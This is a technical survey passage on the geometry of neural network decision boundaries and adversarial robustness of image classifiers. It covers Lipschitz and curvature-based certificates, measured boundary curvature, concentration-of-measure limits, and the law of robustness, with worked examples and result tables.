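Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that robustness requires larger models in such settings. The theorem supports this much less than it appears to from the numbers, because a small network can have an enormous number of regions. For d = 100, one hidden layer of 2,400 units is enough to separate the classes with the required robustness. For each input coordinate x, the network uses 24 units to approximate x² by 24 straight segments between −2.1 and 2.1, and it adds up the results. The sum exceeds the squared distance from the centre by at most 0.77. It is below 4.4 wherever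 the distance is at most 1.9, since 1.9² + 0.77 = 4.38, and above 4.4 wherever the distance is at least 2.1, so a threshold at 4.4 separates the classes.

A separate theorem by Grigsby and Lindsey, which Huchette and colleagues cite, does set a minimum width. If a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, each of its decision regions is either empty or unbounded. Such a network cannot enclose the inner sphere, so for d = 100 at least one hidden layer needs more than 100 units. The exponential bound rules out any method that lists all the pieces of the boundary, even though the function itself can be described in a few lines.

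### Why corners weaken efficient certificates

A piecewise linear network can have a perfectly robust boundary that an efficient method fails to certify. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, attributes this to corners in the boundary. The points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a flat boundary form a parallel flat surface, but around the outside of a corner they form a rounded surface. A Lipschitz certificate of a given size covers the points where the score exceeds a fixed value. On a piecewise linear network, the edge of that set is made of flat pieces, so it cannot match the rounded surface exactly.

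For example, the score f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1 and a decision boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. At (0.8, 0.8), the certificate is 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.13 away. With d inputs and the score max(x₁, …, x_d), the certificate at (0.8, …, 0.8) is still 0.8, while the distance to the boundary is 0.8√d, or 8 for 100 inputs.

Leino also calculates how much of the space near a corner this affects. In the cube of side ε just outside the corner, where every coordinate is between 0 and ε, no point gets a certificate of size ε, although only points within ε of the corner are fragile. Fragile points make up 79% of the cube for two inputs and 0.25% for ten, so with ten inputs nearly the whole cube is robust but uncertified.

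A score equal to the signed distance to the boundary would give exact certificates. Just outside the corner, however, that distance is √(x₁² + x₂²), which a piecewise linear network can only approximate, using more regions for a closer fit. In an experiment by Leino with two inputs and data that curve around a right-angled corner, two hidden units were enough for a boundary robust at every data point. The network needed about 200 units for Lipschitz certificates to cover nearly all the points, and 20 were not enough.

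The extra regions also have to be in the right places. Training rounds off the score's corners only where training inputs need it, so a test input near another corner may be robust and still not get a certificate. This could partly explain why the 1-Lipschitz networks of Prach and Lampert did so much worse on test images than on training images. Nobody has measured how much corners contribute to that difference.

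The argument applies to ℓ2 but not to ℓ∞, where the perturbation ball is a polytope, so the points at a fixed distance from a piecewise linear boundary again form flat pieces. It also does not cover exact methods such as GeoCert, which avoid the limit but take exponential time in the worst case, or randomized smoothing, which rounds the corners by averaging. Leino suggests designing smooth activation functions for Lipschitz networks, but a network with such units would have no linear regions for GeoCert to explore.

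## How near and how curved decision boundaries are

A network with smooth units has a decision boundary that bends gradually instead of at corners. Curvature measures how sharply the boundary bends. Researchers have measured curvature to explain why adversarial examples exist, and a proved limit on a related quantity gives a certificate of robustness.

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has curvature 0. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. Its curvature in a given direction is the curvature of the curve where it meets the plane containing that direction and the perpendicular to the surface. With n inputs, each point on the decision boundary has n − 1 principal directions, which are at right angles to one another and include the directions of greatest and least curvature. The curvatures along them are the principal curvatures. On a sphere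 of radius r, they all have size 1/r. On a cylinder of radius r, the curvature has size 1/r around the cylinder and is 0 along its length.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give a formula for these values. Let F be the true class's score minus a rival's, ∇F its gradient (the list of its slopes), H its matrix of second derivatives, and v a direction of length 1 along the boundary. The curvature in direction v is

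κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂.

For example, F = 4 − x₁² − x₂² is positive inside a circle of radius 2. Its second derivative is −2 in every direction and its gradient has length 4 on the circle, so κ = −2/4 = −1/2. The magnitude matches the curvature of a circle of radius r, which is 1/r. The sign is negative because the boundary curves around the true class's region, and it would be positive if the boundary bulged into that region.

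Because a ReLU network's decision boundary bends only at the borders between its linear regions, the curvature formula gives 0 at almost every point and no value at the corners. Similarly, a regular polygon with 1,000 sides looks like a circle, but its curvature is 0 everywhere except at its corners. Researchers therefore either replace ReLU with a smooth function or compare slopes at points a small distance apart, which averages over many corners.

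### Measurements around test images

Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the nearest boundary point they could find for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. Different images shared many of the curved directions, and the networks were most vulnerable in these directions. When projected onto the space spanned by 200 shared directions collected from training images, adversarial changes kept 0.60 to 0.64 of their length, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

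A much fuller survey followed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all correctly classified. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. Use an attack to find the shortest change that leads to a wrong label.
2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat until there are 50.
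3. Pick 100 random directions that combine these changes, and search along each for the boundary.

They did this for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of images for which the attack reached the boundary within a given ℓ2 distance.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
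|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With ordinary training, every image had a boundary within 0.5 in at least ten perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly up to the 50th direction, mostly over the first few. It also varied little in the directions that lie between these, although in some cases the boundary was much farther away. The distances in these in-between directions are somewhat biased towards nearby boundaries, because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points outside the valid range of pixel values. That removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

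Having so many near directions is evidence that the boundary bends. If the boundary with a rival class were flat, it would be at a right angle to the shortest path from the image, so any direction perpendicular to that path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes for each image, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine perpendicular directions, but the search found 50. The argument is approximate because an attack may miss the shortest path, but it fits the bias towards negative curvature that Fawzi and colleagues found.

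Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at ten boundary points around each of 50 of the images. They used smooth ELU units, which output z when z is positive and e^z − 1 otherwise. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Curvature was larger in the directions the attack found than in random ones, and larger at boundary points near an image than at points between two test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, most of all near the images.

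The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results, though the team could measure its curvature around only ten images. On MNIST, the distances varied less across five training seeds than across images.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lie across the decision boundary. On ResNet-50, the mix of nearby classes became more varied for eight of the ten true classes, all except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the nearby classes then depend less on which objects resemble each other. On the larger network, the mix became more varied for only six of the ten, so the effect may be specific to ResNet-50.

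They also argue that earlier papers calculated curvature incorrectly, and they test the old formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For a 2016 formula by Poole and others, the average error is 1/(nr) in n dimensions. An extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, alongside n − 1 correct values, would produce exactly this error, so the formula seems otherwise sound. The version that Fawzi and colleagues printed has a more serious fault because it does not scale the gradient to length 1. Their experiments may still have included that step, and the new measurements agree with their main findings.

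### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

The low-probability pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed would be scattered densely through the space of images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier is almost always right, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce anything so strange.

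If the pockets were isolated, the distance to the boundary should change abruptly with direction. Paiton and colleagues found that it grows smoothly instead, which also counts against a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. In separate evidence from an ImageNet classifier, Fawzi and colleagues paired ordinary images with images of other things that an attack had caused it to put in the same class. For all 1,000 pairs, they found a path between the two images along which the label stayed the same at every point they checked. The altered images therefore seem to belong to the same large region as ordinary members of the class.

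Szegedy and colleagues were right that random noise rarely causes these errors. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length within any given set of 50 perpendicular directions. So adversarial examples can fill a continuous region in 50 such directions and still make up a tiny share of the perturbation ball.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of networks in high dimensions. Tanay and Griffin reply that a linear score also grows with the number of inputs, so the relative effect of a small change need not grow. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. Enlarged digits contain little new information, so the result may not hold for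 real high-resolution photographs.

Their other counterexample uses images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker can reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice, so linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. The results of Paiton and colleagues partly support the linearity explanation. They found the large continuous regions of error that Goodfellow and colleagues expected, but they also found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter and more distant, so flatness cannot be what makes a network fragile.

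Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation without misclassifying any data. Suppose one class lies at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, and x₂ is 0 for all the data. The upright boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from both classes. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 also separates them, but is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each. Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by the angle between a linear classifier and one that picks the class with the nearest average image. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation) kept this angle small, and a weak one let the boundary tilt.

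*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, but Paiton and colleagues did not test this. A single flat, tilted boundary would explain only one near direction for each rival class, so tilting alone does not account for 50 such directions.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a curved version of this picture. They assume that natural images lie on or near a thin sheet, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole sheet. Later, it develops shallow dimples and passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The shortest path across the boundary is then perpendicular to the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes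 are tiny and look like noise rather than like the new class. They observed both phases when they trained small networks on a line of points in two dimensions and a flat sheet of points in three.

The model could also explain a puzzling experiment by Ilyas and others in 2019. They altered each training image so that one network gave it a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images and their wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. According to Shamir and colleagues, the alterations moved the images across the boundary, for instance cats downwards and guacamoles upwards. A boundary that fits the moved images and their wrong labels ends up close to the original one.

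The dimpled manifold model seems to conflict with the new measurements of how adversarial training changes the boundary. Shamir and colleagues expect it to make the dimples deeper, with sharper turns. If the boundary were a wave of height h whose peaks and troughs lay a distance s apart, its curvature at the peaks would be h(π/s)², so doubling the depth would double the curvature next to the images. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries there. This does not refute the model, because a deep dimple could still have a flat bottom and steep sides, and measurements taken only at the nearest boundary points would miss the sides.

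### From curvature to a certificate

A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the margin fell at the steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary. If the slope at the input is gentle and can steepen only gradually, the boundary must be farther away than this certificate guarantees. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a certificate, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) reduced it to a short formula.

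Let m be the margin over a rival at x, g the length of the margin's gradient there, and K a proved upper limit on the size of its second derivative in any direction. At distance s from x, the margin can fall at a rate of at most g + Ks. Adding this up over a path of length r gives a total fall of at most gr + Kr²/2, so the margin stays positive as long as

r < (√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K.

The certificate is the smallest such value over all rivals. For example, the margin 1 − x₁² − x₂² has K = 2, and its boundary is a circle of radius 1. At (0.5, 0), m = 0.75 and g = 1, so the certificate is (√(1 + 3) − 1)/2 = 0.5, the exact distance to the circle. The slope inside the circle reaches 2, so a Lipschitz certificate would be only 0.75/2 = 0.375.

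K limits how sharply the score bends. The boundary's curvature is at most K divided by the length of the score's gradient at the boundary, so the boundary can bend sharply even when K is small, if the gradient there is close to zero. Rescaling all the scores changes K, as it does L, without changing the boundary.

To find K for a whole network, Entesari and colleagues combine limits for its layers. Suppose a function of one input has slope at most a and second derivative at most A, and the next function, applied to its output, has limits b and B. The combined function then has slope at most ab and second derivative at most bA + a²B. With a = b = 2 and A = B = 1, the limit on the second derivative is 6. These limits grow quickly with depth, for the same reason that products of Lipschitz constants do. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, however, a and b are 1 and the limit on the second derivative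 is just the sum A + B.

Singla and Feizi use a more elaborate calculation that sometimes gives the exact robust radius. They minimise half the squared distance from x plus η times the margin. When η lies in a range set by the bounds on the second derivative, this sum is convex, so they can reliably find its minimum. The best value of η gives a certificate, and if the resulting point lies exactly on the boundary, no boundary point is closer to x.

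This seldom works with ordinary training, so they added a penalty on K to the training loss. On MNIST networks with 1,024 smooth units per layer, the share of images for which the program provably found the closest boundary point rose from 2.24% to 44.17% with two layers, and from 0.01% to 19.53% with four. With three layers and no adversarial training, the penalty also raised certified accuracy from 0% to 88.33%, while standard accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

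At the larger ℓ2 radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial training. Certified accuracy was 69.79% with two layers, 57.78% with three and 53.19% with four, compared with about 45% for the best rival method in each case. These figures may be too high, because by default they certified each image only against the runner-up class, and another class can have a closer boundary. They also used only 150 images. The method needs differentiable units, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks, although they adapted it to those with two layers.

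Entesari and colleagues handle convolutions and residual networks. They need only a limit on how fast the activation function's slope changes, so they can include ELU, whose second derivative does not exist at 0. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ2 radii, with LipNeXt for comparison. SLL is a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
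|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected layers, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |

Limiting curvature improved the 1-Lipschitz network's certificates, especially at larger radii, but lowered its standard accuracy by four points. All the curvature-based results are far below LipNeXt's, but they come from much smaller networks, with at most 4 million parameters. Nobody has shown what a curvature penalty would add to a large modern Lipschitz network.

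A limit on the second derivative can also prove that an adversarial example exists, because it guarantees a minimum drop in the margin along the steepest direction. For one network with 56.19% standard accuracy, certificates and proofs of this kind together placed the true robust accuracy at 36/255 between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack had already lowered the upper limit to 48.46%, so these proofs avoid the need to run an attack but do not narrow the range.

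### Flattening without a proof

Other methods reduce curvature without proving a limit on it. Singla and Feizi cite two from 2019, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others and by Qin and others, which penalise an estimate of curvature at the training inputs. Networks trained this way resist attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones. An estimate at one input does not limit the slope elsewhere in the ball, so the formula for r cannot use it.

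*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists further ways to reduce curvature with respect to the input, including smoother activation functions, but it aims to stabilise explanations of a network's answers and does not certify the answers themselves. Some papers on robustness use "curvature" to mean how the loss bends as the network's weights change. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures the loss's curvature in this sense. Curvature with respect to the weights does not give a robust radius either.

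Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, assign each class its own block of features, the values that a network computes before its final layer, and penalise activity outside the block. Under their "certified robustness" result, the label cannot change if the features lie entirely within the right block and then move by less than a distance τ. This is easy to misread, because the result alone certifies nothing about images: it does not limit how far a small change to the image can move the features. With a proved Lipschitz constant L for the layers that compute the features, it would give an input radius of τ/L.

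### How far measured geometry can be trusted

The main objection to using measured geometry for guarantees is that the measurements only sample the boundary. Paiton and colleagues find every distance with an attack, so, as they acknowledge, each one is an upper bound on the robust radius in the directions searched. Their curvature values for ResNet-50 come from about 500 points per network, on a surface with 3,071 dimensions. A narrow spike of another class could come much closer to an image without affecting any of these numbers.

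Adversarially trained networks illustrate the difference between sampled and proved values. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary near test images. Singla and Feizi, studying different networks, found that the score of their small MNIST networks still had high curvature after adversarial training unless the loss included a penalty on K. A certificate needs a limit on the score's curvature, which flat boundaries at sampled points do not provide.

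Measured geometry can still guide training and verification. Boundaries were found to curve most in the vulnerable directions, which is a reason to penalise curvature, and the MNIST results show that penalising a provable limit can make certificates possible where there were none. A verifier could also search for counterexamples along the shared curved directions first, though Paiton and colleagues did not test this. Better measurements may also come from *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), which estimates how much of the input space lies within a small distance of the boundary. When that distance is small enough, this volume is proportional to the boundary's area. Comparing volumes at different distances might reveal the boundary's average curvature, but the paper leaves that to future work.

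*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) offers a general theory of such quantities. In this theory, the data lie on a smooth manifold, and a probability measure describes how common each part is. For each input x, the "escape energy" φ(x) is the least energy needed to reach the decision boundary along an allowed path. If every path is allowed and energy is measured as straight-line distance, φ(x) is the robust radius. If only changes in brightness are allowed, φ(x) is at least as large, because there are fewer ways to reach the boundary.

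The escape set at level δ contains the inputs with φ(x) ≤ δ. Its probability is the share of the data that a change of size δ can move to the boundary, and Huang derives laws for how this share grows with δ. The theory also distinguishes whether a short route to the boundary exists from whether a particular attack can find it.

Huang describes the theory's scope as "structural rather than algorithmic". The theory takes φ as given and provides no way to calculate it for a trained network. With distance as the cost, calculating φ would mean finding the exact robust radius at every input, which is already hard for complete verifiers to do for a single input.

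## Limits set by the geometry of the data

Curvature and distance describe the boundary of one trained network, but some theorems apply to every possible classifier. They show that for certain distributions of inputs, most inputs lie close to an error or to a change of label. Where such a theorem applies, those inputs cannot be certified beyond a certain radius, even with better training or a better verifier.

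People often cite these theorems as proof that adversarial examples are unavoidable. That argument holds only if natural inputs are spread out as the theorems assume, the classifier errs on a noticeable share of them, and the distances in the theorems are small by practical standards.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The northern hemisphere and a strip 640 km wide just south of the equator, about a tenth of the Earth's radius, together cover 55% of the Earth's surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of width 0.1 next to it cover about 99%.

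On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. For n = 500, it is within 0.09 of zero for 95% of points, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. By an isoperimetric inequality that goes back to Paul Lévy, widening any set that covers half the sphere adds at least as much area as widening a hemisphere by the same distance. For n = 500, about 99% of points are therefore within 0.1 of any such set.

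*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a task with two classes, which lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Suppose that n = 500 and a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere.

1. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole.
2. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts at a height of Φ⁻¹(0.99)/√n = 2.33/22.4, or 0.104.
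3. Most points have a height near 0, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.104.

No classifier with a 1% error rate can do better than a distance of 0.104. That is short, since two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles this distance, to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points of this kind, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. For every network with a measurable error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, so the error rate almost entirely explains the networks' fragility on this task.

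The theorem does not rule out a classifier without errors, and this task has a simple one. It compares the length of the input with 1.15 and is robust at every point to any ℓ2 change below 0.15. A learning method can also find a robust classifier from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere all link up, while points on the outer sphere remain isolated because they are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from the inner ones. A small change to a new point barely affects these distances.

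### From spheres to other spaces

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general version for any space in which measure concentrates. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and that widening any set containing half of the probability by a distance b makes it cover more than 99%. If half of the inputs were farther than b from every error, widening that half by b would cover more than 99% of the probability and so reach some errors, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Widening that set by another b covers more than 99% of the probability, so more than 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error.

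According to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), an adversary who can change on the order of √n bits in strings of n random bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For example, let n = 10,000 and let the errors be the 1% of strings with the most ones, which have at least 5,116. Half of all strings have 5,000 or more ones, so changing about 116 zeros to ones, or 1.2% of the string, is enough to turn any of them into an error.

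These results need a classifier that makes errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates them from bounds that hold for every classifier, including one that makes none. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound of this stronger kind for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which together form a cube. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube, then the share of that class which it misclassifies, or which lies within ℓ2 distance ε of another label, is at least

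1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the cube. If a class fills a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and for ε = 1 the share is 99.7%. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n and is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The formula's result depends heavily on U, which can be enormous. Suppose every value in one class lies between 0 and 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, the class then fits within 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then gives a positive share only once ε reaches about 18.4, whereas changing every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of only 1.74.

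For ℓ∞, the theorem is weak even if U is small. At ε = 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version guarantees a label change for only 13% of a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue that the number of pixels is not itself the cause of fragility. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles all ℓ2 distances. They proved that the change needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the length of the image. In their experiments, classifiers with ordinary training became more fragile on enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the theorem. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more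 fragile than those for 56 × 56 digits, although both have almost the same number of inputs. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

### Do photographs concentrate?

Suppose most images lie within ε of every set that holds at least 5% of the images. The errors of a classifier with a 5% error rate form such a set, so no such classifier can be robust at ε. Researchers measure concentration in real images by searching for a counterexample, which is a set of at least that size with few images near it. If one exists, concentration alone does not make robustness impossible.

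Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched among sets containing everything outside a group of boxes. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. The distance formula for linear classifiers applies to half-spaces. Both teams used one half of the data to choose a set and the other half to measure it.

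| Data | ε (ℓ∞) | Share in the error set | Share within ε of it, 2019 search | Share within ε of it, 2021 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | about 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | about 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Concentration therefore does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 5% of images wrong but is correct throughout the ball of radius 8/255 around 93.7% of all images. Prescott and colleagues checked their search on Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. When sets holding half of the data were expanded by ε = 1, the smallest share of the data it found them to cover was 84.18%, compared with a true minimum of 84.13%.

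The limit that holds on a sphere doesn't apply to photographs, because they vary a great deal in a few directions. If the error set is the darkest 5% of images, a change of 8/255 per pixel can't turn most other images into errors. It moves an image's average brightness by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and photographs differ in brightness by much more than that. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, so no choice of direction puts the errors farther from the other points.

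Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap on MNIST. The digits were an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a half-space containing 1% of them, but 1.3 from the nearest error of a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate.

These error sets are hypothetical, and nobody has shown how to train a classifier whose errors fall in them. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to error sets made of such images. This lowers the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested, so the 93.7% is probably too optimistic for classifiers that people can train.

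Concentration might still apply indirectly. Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi pointed out in 2018 that if a smooth generator turns random Gaussian codes into images, the concentration of the codes carries over to the images. When the codes form two equal classes, at least 95% of them lie within a distance of 2 of the other class. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, a change of at most 2L is enough to alter the label of 95% of its images. Whether 2L is small depends on the generator, and Prescott and colleagues note that generated images may differ from real ones.

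The error rate is also a poor guide to robustness on images. A more robust classifier must make fewer errors on the spheres, but this doesn't hold for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 6.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images and withstands attacks on 73.7%, while ordinary networks misclassify a tenth as many unmodified images and withstand attacks on almost none.

Even if photographs did fill a sphere evenly, the theorem would not explain the fragility of ordinary networks. An image with n values of typical size 0.5 has length 0.5√n. With a 1% error rate, the bound on the average distance is 2.33/√n times that length. The √n cancels, so the bound is 1.16 for images of any size. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50 within 0.25 of 98% of CIFAR-10 images, several times closer than the bound requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a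 book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Classes that lie far apart

A perfectly robust classifier can exist only if different classes do not come too close to each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The figures for these two datasets leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

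| Data | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε, so perturbation balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier then exists. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label does not change. Dividing the distances by r gives scores with Lipschitz constant 1/r, which also certifies the classifier's robustness. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual ε of 8/255.

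The theorem applies to complete classes, such as every possible picture of a cat, and no dataset contains a complete class. A program that has only the training images can compute the distance to the nearest of them, but classifying by that distance gives a different classifier, which is often wrong on new images. The measured distances might also shrink with more data. Attacks at 8/255 can already turn a picture into one that people assign to another class. CIFAR-10 evidently contains no pairs of images that close together in different classes, which suggests that such pairs are rare among natural photographs.

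Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the data lies in sets that take up a tiny share of the input space, and that one does exist if the sets for different classes are also far enough apart. This is consistent with the cube theorem, where a large U makes the bound too weak to rule out robustness. Data "concentrated" on small sets in this sense favours robustness and should not be confused with concentration of measure, which works against it.

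Learning a robust classifier can require many samples even when the data have few dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a k-dimensional sheet in a space with many more dimensions. A robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the sheet. This region extends in every direction of the space, but the data do not vary in most of those directions. They proved that nearest-neighbour classification can be robust with a number of samples that depends on k and not on the full dimension. In the same settings, achieving robustness through correctness inside balls around the training points can require far more samples.

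### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions. Any such function that fits noisy labels closely must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. They assume the following:

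- The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy isoperimetry: on most inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average. A mixture of several such distributions also works.
- The labels contain random noise, and the function's training error is below the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.
- The weights are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function changes smoothly with them.

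The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. If L is small, isoperimetry keeps the function nearly constant on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels of 1 and −1. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the bound on the probability that at least one fits is N times as large. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for a fit to be likely.

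CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. Under the law, a network with 1.5 million parameters must have L of at least about 10, and reaching L = 1 takes about 154 million parameters. Memorising the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about 50,000 parameters. The law is close to the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every training point with its label and place a smooth bump on each.

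The law by itself does not appear to prevent small networks from having useful ℓ2 certificates at the radii used in practice. If the scores are 1 and −1, a Lipschitz constant of L = 10 guarantees a radius of 0.1 for inputs of length 1. A CIFAR-10 image with values of typical size 0.5 has length 27.7, so the radius in pixel units is about 2.8, almost 20 times the usual 36/255. This calculation ignores constants that could change the result considerably.

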